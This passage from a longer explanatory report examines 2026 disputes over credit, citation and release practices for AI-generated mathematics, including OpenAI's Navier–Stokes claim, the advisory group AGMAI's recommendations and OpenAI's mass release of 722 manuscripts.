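Around 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten more results, this time by an internal version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* originally said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Within days, mathematicians objected to how OpenAI had treated earlier work on two of the problems.

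In one result, Astra lowered the proven upper limit on how much of a space equal-sized balls can fill in 1,000 dimensions or more. Its proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016. OpenAI presented the argument as new in its paper. Miller said that the company was deliberately and systematically "running roughshod over the work of others", and that this pointed to research misconduct (Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*).

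The other result concerns groups, which are sets of mathematical objects that combine by fixed rules, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and Astra showed that at least one isn't. The key step combines ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

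Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned by the result until he read it as he would read a human's work and found it less novel than it had first appeared. The 2016 and 2019 papers had already made progress on the problem. He thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas correctly in their paper, but that there was also a "big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible".

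Most readers of OpenAI's original sentence would conclude that the field had been stuck for ten years. OpenAI could argue that there had literally been no progress "on the main result", because whether all groups are sofic is a yes-or-no question that nobody had answered until August.

Another of the ten problems shows how much partial progress this wording can hide. It concerns games in which two players can't communicate but share quantum particles. If they play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning every copy should shrink, and the question is how fast. Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that it shrinks at least polynomially, and Astra proved that it shrinks exponentially. If the chance of winning n copies fell as 1/n, it would be 1% for 100 copies, but if it fell as 0.9ⁿ, it would be about 0.003%. That is a big improvement, but it builds on Yuen's work. In *OpenAI's Unreleased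 Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes Yuen, who said he was gratified that the proof "starts from where my paper left off". An OpenAI researcher had sent Yuen the write-up a couple of days before he commented.

OpenAI later made the sentence about the lost decade more accurate. A spokesperson told Scientific American the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians", and would make small updates to the paper that week. Human mathematicians do add missing references when someone points them out. But the complaint was about credit, so taking responsibility for correctness doesn't address it.

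Miller's charge of misconduct needs more evidence than a missing citation. Universities generally reserve that word for knowing or reckless acts, and Miller hasn't shown that anyone at OpenAI knew of his argument and chose to leave it out. The charge of carelessness is much stronger. Wood had described this exact fault in public more than two months earlier, and OpenAI had access to specialists who could have looked for it.

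### Who deserves credit for a combination?

If one paper proves that every object of type A is also of type B, and another constructs an object of type A, anyone who reads both can conclude that an object of type B exists. That conclusion may be new and important, and the person who draws it deserves credit for noticing the connection, but most of the proof is in the two earlier papers. Mathematicians handle this by citing both papers and saying which step is new.

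Language models make this harder because nobody can easily tell where an idea in the output came from. The training data may have included Miller's paper or later papers that used the argument, or the model may have derived the argument independently. The proof could be identical in each case. The model's own account is unreliable because it has no record of which training documents shaped its answer.

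The difference doesn't matter much for deciding whom to cite. A mathematician who independently rediscovers a published argument still cites the earlier paper once they learn of it. So instead of tracing where a model's ideas came from, which is difficult, a company can search the literature for similar arguments, as the Leiden Declaration calls for, and have specialists point out what it missed. AI can help with the search, as it did with the Erdős problems.

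When OpenAI announced the ten results, it said that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work. That is a sensible rule for dividing credit between the model and the staff who ran it, but it gives no credit to the people whose papers the model used.

It is also unclear how much credit belonged to Astra in particular. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable and had solutions to five within 24 hours. He said he had used a generic prompt and cut off internet access. Gary Marcus mocked OpenAI for having no control group. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI should have given its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same problems and a similar budget, but he points out that Alpöge already knew which problems an AI could solve. Someone who picks problems without that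 knowledge will waste many attempts.

OpenAI said finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000. Brown acknowledged that the company had also failed to solve other major problems, and Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many. Senén Barro, a computer scientist at the University of Santiago de Compostela, compared this to announcing a lottery win without counting the losing tickets. He considers promotion legitimate as long as the company doesn't mislead people or conceal relevant information (Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*).

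### What OpenAI and its rivals proved about fluids

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations was more serious, because it involved unpublished work. For a fluid with velocity u and pressure p, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here ν is the viscosity, or internal friction, and f is an outside force such as gravity or the push of a propeller. Setting ν to zero gives the simpler Euler equations. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. In C and D, a flow can break down under a smooth outside force.

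Most specialists ignored the force, but Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, made it central to their method. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they build an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions in layers and combine them into one that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. The remaining problem was to make the combined force smooth enough to satisfy the Clay Institute's conditions.

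Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge spent about a year on that problem, using AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and succeeded for the Euler equations. OpenAI then succeeded for Navier–Stokes and proved statements C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) also says that the company's agents had first shown that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force.

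| Date in 2026 | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge prove blow-up for Euler with a smooth force | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | They finish checking the proof in Lean | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and sets the model to work on all the open ones | OpenAI |
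| 3 September | Buckmaster emails an OpenAI mathematician about the rumours | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find a Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes its Lean check and talks to Buckmaster | Both |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish, just before midnight | Public record |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes | Public record |

Both groups owe the central idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. According to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), OpenAI's paper cites their work and Fan Zheng's. However, OpenAI names none of the three in the main text of its announcement, which covers the problem's history from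 Navier and Stokes through a 1934 result to the Clay Institute's prize. Fournier-Facio had complained in August about the same difference between OpenAI's papers and its publicity.

Some mathematicians may also feel that OpenAI solved the problem through a loophole. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that many experts think of the problem without the outside force, and that the proof may not extend to that version. OpenAI's claim is accurate for the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, and the company said which statements it had proved.

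### What did OpenAI know?

OpenAI says a rumour prompted its effort. Sam Altman wrote that the company had heard Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem and was "curious if ours could do it too" (Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026)). OpenAI says it realised only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. The dispute is over whether OpenAI also learned their method.

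Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to the outside force after hearing about his work. He took this as a warning sign because he knew of almost nobody else using that approach. OpenAI replies that it gave all four of the Clay Institute's statements to different groups of agents, then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes after their success with Euler. It also says its researchers saw none of the pair's work before publication.

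The similarity between the methods is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published the approach, OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and two of the four official statements mention the force. OpenAI's separate Euler result is evidence against copying. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, said the agents reached that result by totally different means from the pair's (Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). A team that had copied Buckmaster's approach would more naturally have started with his version of the Euler problem. But this doesn't rule out a hint that the force was worth trying.

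Stories about how the news reached OpenAI remain rumours. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit had heard that Alpöge told colleagues at Anthropic he was close to a solution, and that this somehow reached OpenAI, possibly with information about the method. He adds in *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026) that the earliest public rumour he could find dated from 4 September, although OpenAI says it started on the 1st and Altman described "rumors on the internet". OpenAI may have seen a post that Woit missed, or it may have heard privately.

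By 3 September, at least one OpenAI mathematician knew that Buckmaster and Alpöge had something to publish, because Buckmaster had emailed him. The email didn't name the problem or the method. The mathematician replied that details would help "to avoid competing" and offered computing power. Buckmaster asked to talk the following week, and OpenAI's agents finished two days later.

The other possible route is through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts throughout the project. On 8 September OpenAI said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that it thought it unlikely, but couldn't rule out, that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. The next day, it told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced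 the system in any way, including through training (Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*).

The later statement is firmer but narrower. It covers only Buckmaster's prompts from the weeks in which the pair made their breakthrough, not the earlier months of the project or anything Alpöge typed. Both statements could therefore be true. Buckmaster publicly questioned OpenAI's remark that it had been training the new model since 28 August (Buckmaster, 2026, in *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*). The pair had finished their Lean check six days before that date, so their work could have entered the training data, but the timing is not evidence that it did.

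Buckmaster wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he wasn't accusing anyone. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists what would settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and the agents' logs. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, but people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out.

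### The offer of authorship

OpenAI contacted Alpöge and Buckmaster on 6 September, believing that the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes. Bubeck has confirmed writing to Alpöge that an internal model had found a proof "with very little human input" and that all the academic accolades should go to Alpöge and Buckmaster. The talks then went badly, and no outsider has verified either side's account of them.

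Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck says he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from his own work. The two statements may be about different papers. Both men describe a proposal for Buckmaster to write up OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Bubeck admits saying this would be simpler if Alpöge didn't work for Anthropic. Bubeck felt that a rival's employee shouldn't be an author of OpenAI's work. Alpöge could therefore have kept full credit for the Euler paper and still been excluded from the more famous Navier–Stokes paper.

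The proposal is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August rule about human authorship of AI-generated proofs. Buckmaster, who declined the proposal, had neither contributed to the proof nor seen it. He would have acknowledged that a model had found it, so readers wouldn't have been deceived, but his name would have come first on a result that OpenAI's system had produced.

When Buckmaster said he might go public, Bubeck asked, according to Buckmaster, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck says he was asking why anyone would risk a career over unfounded accusations. He has apologised for "this extremely poor choice of words" and says he withdrew them at once. Altman said Bubeck and his colleagues had acted with integrity and generosity.

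Buckmaster also says the claim of very little human input turned out to be untrue. OpenAI's own description partly supports him. Its staff chose which problems to pursue, moved agents between them, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, compared the team to a bumblebee "cross-pollinating across different groups" (Metz, in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*). Bubeck says nobody on the team knew enough about fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. If so, the staff managed the search and the model supplied the proof, but a reader who heard only "very little human input" would probably imagine that someone asked the model one question and got an answer.

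### Racing and its costs

Mathematicians don't own the problems they work on, and hearing that a rival is close has always made people work faster. People have also mentioned an approach to a colleague in the past and later seen that colleague publish something similar. Peter Shor, a mathematician at MIT, described such a case in a comment on Woit's post. OpenAI broke no established norm by trying the problem after hearing a rumour. Using a private draft or a leaked method would have broken one, but there is no public proof that OpenAI did either.

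The scale of the competition is new, however. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on Navier–Stokes, and its representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million (Live Science). Buckmaster was one of its customers, and a professor who pays a company for research tools doesn't normally expect it to compete on the same problem with thousands of times the resources.

Readers also lost out, because Buckmaster and Alpöge published before turning their machine-written proof into a paper that people could follow, as they had planned. They brought publication forward once they learned that word had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one of the three papers they released "can only be described as AI slop". If mathematicians come to expect this treatment, they may keep their work secret for longer, which would delay others in learning from it.

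### How Anthropic and Google compare

Anthropic has sometimes disclosed more about how it got a result. When Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, Anthropic disclosed that the model had coordinated about 60 subagents over a day and a half and produced 31 million tokens of text. Axios' *AI is changing math* also reports that staff told Claude to "believe in yourself" after a first run failed. For a project on weaknesses in cryptography, Anthropic disclosed the $100,000 cost and some of its prompts.

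Its record isn't consistent either. An anonymous commenter on Woit's post complained that Alpöge had published several results obtained with Claude, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, without releasing his prompts or transcripts. The commenter also thought Buckmaster should have tried to work with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead of overtaking them with AI. Buckmaster credited both men prominently, but better-equipped competitors had finished their long-running programme too. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to do it themselves.

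Google DeepMind has published some of its mathematics in the traditional way. Its paper on AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for proofs, appeared in the journal Science and reported solutions to nine of 353 Erdős problems, or about 2.5% (Science Media Centre Spain's *AlphaProof Nexus*). OpenAI's August announcement didn't include enough information for readers to calculate a similar success rate. But Google took more than a year to publish the methods behind its 2024 Olympiad result.

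Woit proposes that anyone who proves a theorem with AI should disclose the models, training data, prompts and dates, as experimental scientists describe their equipment. One of his readers objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to document their inspiration, and that a computer-checked proof is already easier to verify than most research. The reader is right about correctness, but a dated log of the prompts can also show whether any of them mentioned somebody else's unpublished idea, which a Lean file can't. OpenAI has published the number of agents, the hours and the general strategy, and says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. Publishing them would let everyone else check its account too.

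Researchers could also protect their priority without rushing. On 22 August, Buckmaster and Alpöge could have posted a cryptographic hash of their Lean file, as Anthropic did for software flaws it couldn't yet reveal. That would have shown they had the file by that date without revealing their method to OpenAI. In 1676 the scientist Robert Hooke did much the same when he published his law of springs as an anagram. A hash wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from solving Navier–Stokes first, but the pair could have taken the weeks they wanted to write a readable paper on Euler.

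## Who checks hundreds of results released at once?

Two weeks after its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI said the same internal model had also solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Its post of 21 September 2026, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, gave no proofs. Anyone halfway through proving a well-known conjecture now had to wonder whether OpenAI had already proved it. OpenAI also had to decide how to release far more mathematics than specialists could read.

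### The advisory group

OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Martin Hairer, who had signed the Fields Medallists' statement, Timothy Gowers, who had not, and Melanie Matchett Wood, who had criticised the missing references in the unit distance proof. The others are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil and the physicist Edward Witten. The members are unpaid, offer advice to any AI company and have no power over what a company does with it.

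The group asked mathematicians how a company should release results like those OpenAI had just announced, and received over 600 replies. It says "a clear plurality" supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people who answer an open request usually care more about the subject than people who don't answer. The replies therefore show the wishes of worried mathematicians that month, but not the views of the whole profession.

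AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026) begins with a request that AI companies stop testing advanced problems on models other researchers can't use. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) quotes the group's warning about a "two-tier system" in which companies with private models leave other mathematicians behind.

The remaining advice is for companies that carry on anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a proof, they should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. If nobody understands the proof yet, the company should have its models search for earlier papers with related ideas and rewrite the proof as a conventional paper. AGMAI wants companies to do this work themselves so that mathematicians don't have to later. It also asks for the prompts, the cost, a formal proof where possible, and an account of the problems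 the model failed to solve.

Finally, companies should pay for the work of understanding what they release. AGMAI thinks existing non-profit institutions should decide who gets the money, because otherwise a company could steer research towards its own results.

Some of these requests are in tension. The group wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible, but also to search the literature and rewrite every proof first. OpenAI published its results a week after receiving this advice, so it's hard to blame the company for not polishing hundreds of papers. But AGMAI asked companies only to do the best they could with their own models, which can rewrite a paper much faster than a person can.

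### What OpenAI released

On 6 October, OpenAI announced a public repository of new results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It contained 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families, each about one problem or a few closely related ones. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. For Navier–Stokes, by contrast, it had run about 10,000 agents at once.

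Two results didn't follow the standard procedure. One proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. The other concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that the relevant zeros lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and that the Riemann hypothesis places them all on the centre line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge. OpenAI's model showed that none lie beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8, which removes a quarter of the strip. A person edited the zeta function paper to make it easier to read.

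OpenAI wrote that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. The table compares the release with what the group had asked for.

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Continued, and defended the practice | No |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own, but kept earlier versions public | Partly |
| Find and cite related work | Left some citations incomplete | Partly |
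| Write each proof as a readable paper | Published papers of very uneven quality | Partly |
| Publish the prompts | Did so for ten results | Barely |
| Summarise the model's reasoning | Did so for the same ten | Barely |
| Give the time and cost of each result | Gave an average | Partly |
| Provide formal proofs where possible | Provided complete ones for about 42% of the problems | Partly |
| Report comparable failures and how it chose the problems | Reported about 4,000 attempts in total | Partly |
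| Fund human understanding through independent institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes | Not yet |

In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of ignoring the "central premise" of AGMAI's position. This is accurate about the request to stop. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics, but didn't mention that its advisers had asked it not to. However, the association goes too far in accusing OpenAI of "total disregard" for research norms. AGMAI wrote most of its recommendations for companies that would refuse its first request, and OpenAI at least partly followed several of them.

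AGMAI had also asked companies not to use mathematical results to market their models. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it was working to release the model behind the results. That news is useful to researchers, and it also advertises a forthcoming product.

The missing prompts are harder to excuse than the poor writing. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the 372 results, less than 3%. If nearly every result needed only one prompt, OpenAI could have published the rest with very little work. Readers need the prompts because one that only states a conjecture is a much harder test than one that suggests a method or indicates whether the conjecture is true. If OpenAI used the same wording every time, it could have published that wording once with a list of the problems.

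### What the attempt count shows

In August, OpenAI didn't say how many problems its model had tried before solving ten, but this time it gave the number. The model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or roughly 6% of those the model tried. The model settled special cases in another 27%, about 100 problems.

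These percentages are informative but approximate, because 4,000 is a round number and a family of papers may answer more than one question. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. They call the new rate "insanely impressive", and it is, but a mathematician considering such a model for an open problem should expect it to fail most of the time.

The total also doesn't show which kinds of problem the model does worse on. Suppose 1,000 of the problems were famous conjectures and the rest were more specialised questions. The model could have made progress on 30 of the famous ones and 342 of the others, success rates of 3% and about 11%. AGMAI asked for the number of failures on problems of comparable difficulty so that readers could see differences like this.

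Counting the failed attempts also raises the estimated cost of each result. OpenAI reported that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to $100 to $1,000. But OpenAI made about 17 attempts for every full solution. Failed attempts could have cost more or less than successful ones, but if they cost the same, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. That's still cheap for a problem that specialists have worked on for years.

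Gary Marcus mocked the August results for having no control group. His complaint also applies to OpenAI's October announcement, which doesn't compare the new model with one the public can use, so readers can't tell how many of the 372 results required the new model rather than just three hours of computing on a public one.

### How many proofs had a computer checked?

OpenAI published formal proofs for only some of the results. Leech and colleagues put the share at 42% four days after the release. In November, the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, put it at about 45% in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

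The two figures probably measure different things. Leech and colleagues seem to have counted problems (42% of 372, or about 156), while the Xena Project counted papers (45% of 722, or about 325). One problem can have several papers, so the percentages needn't match. OpenAI had also promised to add formal proofs as it obtained them, which could have raised the share by November. Both figures are unrelated to the 45% success rate OpenAI had announced earlier.

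By either count, more than half of the release lacked a complete formal proof. The company warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website.

Someone also has to check that each formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this for the release. The check is easy for some results. The formal statement about the zeta function is nine lines long and uses the definition in Lean's standard mathematical library, so there is little room for a mistake. In other fields, a statement may depend on many new definitions, and a specialist has to check each one. AGMAI recommended that companies supply a separate file containing only the statement. Software can then check that the proof establishes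 that statement, but not whether the statement expresses what mathematicians meant by the conjecture.

### Withdrawals, repairs and the cost of checking

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one sign error caused all three to fail. It invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, 14 more results had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for new mathematics.

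Seventeen papers would be about 2% of the release, but that was the total after four days, when specialists had barely looked at most of the papers. Nobody can estimate the final error rate from that figure without knowing how many papers someone had read carefully.

The three withdrawals also show why checking one paper may not be enough. OpenAI's 62-page paper on whether any algorithm can tell which equations have fractional solutions (Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions) relies on two other new papers from the release. A reader who is 95% confident in each of the three should be only about 86% confident in the final result, if their errors are independent. A formal proof of the whole chain in Lean would remove that doubt, which makes Lean especially useful for results that build on one another.

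Human readers are much slower than the model. If the average result took three hours, the 372 results together took the equivalent of about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needs two weeks to read one of the 722 papers properly, reading them all would take about 30 years of full-time work. Some papers are short, and many specialists can share the work, but they would have to put aside their own research or teaching.

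Other people also had to improve the papers. On 24 October, in *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, postdocs, professors and enthusiasts to help revise OpenAI's manuscripts because the papers "can be difficult to understand and can have incomplete citations". They also asked for people to review the revisions. AGMAI had said companies should do this work before release, but 18 days later mathematicians were looking for volunteers to do it. Another example is the catalogue on Fortnow's site, which sorts 188 papers in theoretical computer science and neighbouring fields and marks those with formal proofs, so that readers can find what concerns them.

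OpenAI promised to fund workshops and conferences, which may eventually compensate for some of this effort. Its announcement didn't include an amount or explain who would choose the recipients. Whatever the amount, the money would arrive after volunteers had begun repairing the papers.

### Admiration for the results and anger at the release

Mathematicians were often most impressed by results close to their own work. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses from the first few days. Tim Santens had thought of the result about the zeta function as "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found that OpenAI's model had solved almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory. He had expected this, but perhaps a year later.

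Roman Sauer studies manifolds, which are higher-dimensional versions of curved surfaces. One of his own tricks is to replace a manifold with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He recognised that the model had used this trick, and two papers related to it, to solve two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. His response is better evidence of mathematical quality than a success rate, because he knew how hard it was to see that the trick would work on these problems.

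Henry Wilton cares about more than a dozen of the problems and expected to need months to check and digest the proofs. He thought a company trying to wreck mathematics as a profession would release results this way. He explained that open problems give mathematicians long-term goals and a way to measure progress, and that the company had removed many of them without giving anyone time to prepare.

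Wilton also complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it selected the problems or how often the model failed. He was wrong about the overall failure rate, since the company had published the number of attempts, but right that readers needed to know more about the selection. His objection that OpenAI doesn't submit its papers to journals is less convincing, because even AGMAI recommends submission only when a mathematician understands the paper.

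Sauer was praising the mathematics, and Wilton was criticising the company that released it. Someone can reasonably think both that the model's proofs are brilliant and that OpenAI should have published them more slowly, with better references.

### "Raw research data"

OpenAI tried a different method on 26 October, when it announced only three results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to study the results and advise on how to release them.

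*OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays a report by The Verge on what the shepherds recommended. The mathematical result proves the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to point in every direction, in any dimension. OpenAI published the AI-generated material at once and left mathematicians to organise their own study of it. The computer science result disproves the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption that certain problems can't be solved much faster than by trying every possibility. OpenAI would set up an outside group to interpret that proof. The third result concerns the mathematical foundations of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. OpenAI withheld it until a panel of experts decided how to publish it.

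Calling the manuscripts raw data gives readers a more accurate idea of what they contain. Someone who opens a "paper" expects an explanation, which many of OpenAI's manuscripts didn't provide. But scientists who publish raw data are normally expected to describe how they collected it and to label it so that others can use it. For OpenAI, that would mean providing the prompts, the failed attempts and the references. The new name therefore doesn't excuse OpenAI from the work AGMAI asked it to do.

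The day before the announcement, AGMAI had advised companies against giving chosen experts early access. It warned that a company that does this benefits from the experts' prestige, gives them an unfair advantage and may cause needless delay. It preferred that companies post everything on a preprint server, with formal proofs and an account of how they chose the problem, and then pay for people to study it. After the announcement, the group urged OpenAI to publish the physics manuscript immediately. OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean proof, which by its own account was now finished.

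Most of the researchers The Verge interviewed approved of consulting outsiders, but several objected to restricting access. Constantin Kogler of the Institute for Advanced Study liked the slower pace but saw no reason to let only a few well-known scientists read a result first. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, disliked letting a large laboratory choose who takes part. He suggested selecting researchers through an open process but conceded that this would probably produce the same leading names. He then asked why OpenAI couldn't publish the proof and set up the expert group at the same time.

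Karch's suggestion seems better than what OpenAI did with the physics result. The experts could still write an explanation, and anyone they had overlooked could start work too. The usual argument for withholding an AI model, that attackers might use it before defenders are ready, doesn't apply to a proof about the forces inside an atomic nucleus. An early reader might catch an embarrassing error, but a Lean proof makes such errors less likely, and other readers might catch them too.

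Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, thought that some people would be unhappy whatever OpenAI chose. That is true of the pace of release, since some researchers want results immediately and others want time to prepare, but it isn't a good reason to withhold prompts or references, which nobody has to read. Xiaoyu He of Georgia Tech thought that people discussing release methods were avoiding the main problem, because no publication plan would change the fact that AI was quickly solving fundamental problems without human researchers and producing proofs that people could hardly read.

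### Paying people to explain AI's proofs

Even if OpenAI publishes everything, someone has to be willing to spend months explaining it. A young mathematician who does this work may have trouble getting a job, because universities mostly reward people who prove a theorem first. On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss this and other problems. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities change whom they reward.

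The participants want departments to recognize in hiring and promotion that turning an important AI-produced proof into readable mathematics is a serious contribution. They also want credit for good questions, formal proofs and software that other mathematicians use. If AI solves a problem that someone is already working on, that person's independent proof or partial progress should still count. This would help the student who was halfway through a proof when OpenAI announced its results, and give mathematicians less reason to rush.

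The summit report also proposes that authors who use a theorem cite whichever account helps the reader most, even if it wasn't the first proof. If a company published an unreadable proof and a graduate student explained it well, most later papers would cite the student. This would reward the student for making the theorem usable and give companies that want recognition a reason to write more clearly. However, people whose ideas went into the original proof could lose citations unless the student's paper named them. The participants want new explanations to cite earlier ones, but if an AI-written proof has incomplete references, the student may not know whom to credit.

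They also want human authors to understand their papers in detail and take responsibility for them, regardless of what a computer has checked. They admit that the transition may give academic staff more work, because staff would have to judge videos, databases and explanations as well as research papers. AGMAI's plan for company funding would help, since the companies that benefit most from a quick announcement would pay for some of the work it creates.

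### Did the criticism change anything?

OpenAI would probably have published some of the October material without being asked, since it had already checked its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean and in August had given the cost of its ten results. Its decision to publish the number of attempts is better evidence that criticism worked. OpenAI left that number out in August, and outside experts complained. AGMAI asked for it in September, and a week later OpenAI published it in a release that it said drew on the group's recommendations.

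The shift from 722 manuscripts to three announced results also addressed a common complaint, although OpenAI may have had fewer major results to announce three weeks later. The company still tested famous problems on private models, and it still decided which experts to approach and whether to follow their advice.

Later releases were small and came with formal proofs. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem, both with Lean versions, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). On 4 December, OpenAI produced six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the shapes of spaces, and proved the main result in Lean, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Readers could trust the main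 theorems immediately, which hadn't been true of most of the October release. But these problems were exceptionally famous, and OpenAI had already given formal proofs for some of its best results in October, so these releases may not show how it will treat less important results.

Critics weren't satisfied, and in November the Hindustan Times carried an article headlined *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The timeline of the Kakeya result suggests that OpenAI could publish faster. Its model found the proof on 18 October and the Lean version was ready the next day, but the company waited another week to publish them. A week is very short by the standards of mathematics journals. OpenAI could have used it to improve the paper or consult the shepherds, but anyone else working on the conjecture would have spent it doing unnecessary work.

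AGMAI can't make OpenAI publish sooner or release the remaining prompts. The shepherds may have more influence, because OpenAI needs their help to turn its manuscripts into mathematics that people understand. They could refuse to organise a study group unless the company gives everyone the proof, the prompts and the list of failures on the same day.

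## Can outside researchers test what laboratories claim?

Anyone can run a published Lean proof through the checker without OpenAI's help. A claim about a closed model is harder to check because only the developer has the model, so outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to share. Since 2023, leading companies have published less about how they build their models. In 2026 they began letting a few selected evaluators work inside their offices.

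### What it takes to repeat a result

What researchers need to test a claim depends on the claim. To repeat a benchmark score, they need the same model version, questions, prompts, harness and setting for how long the model reasons. They also need to run the test several times, because a model's output is partly random. A paying customer can do all this if the developer publishes the test and keeps that version available.

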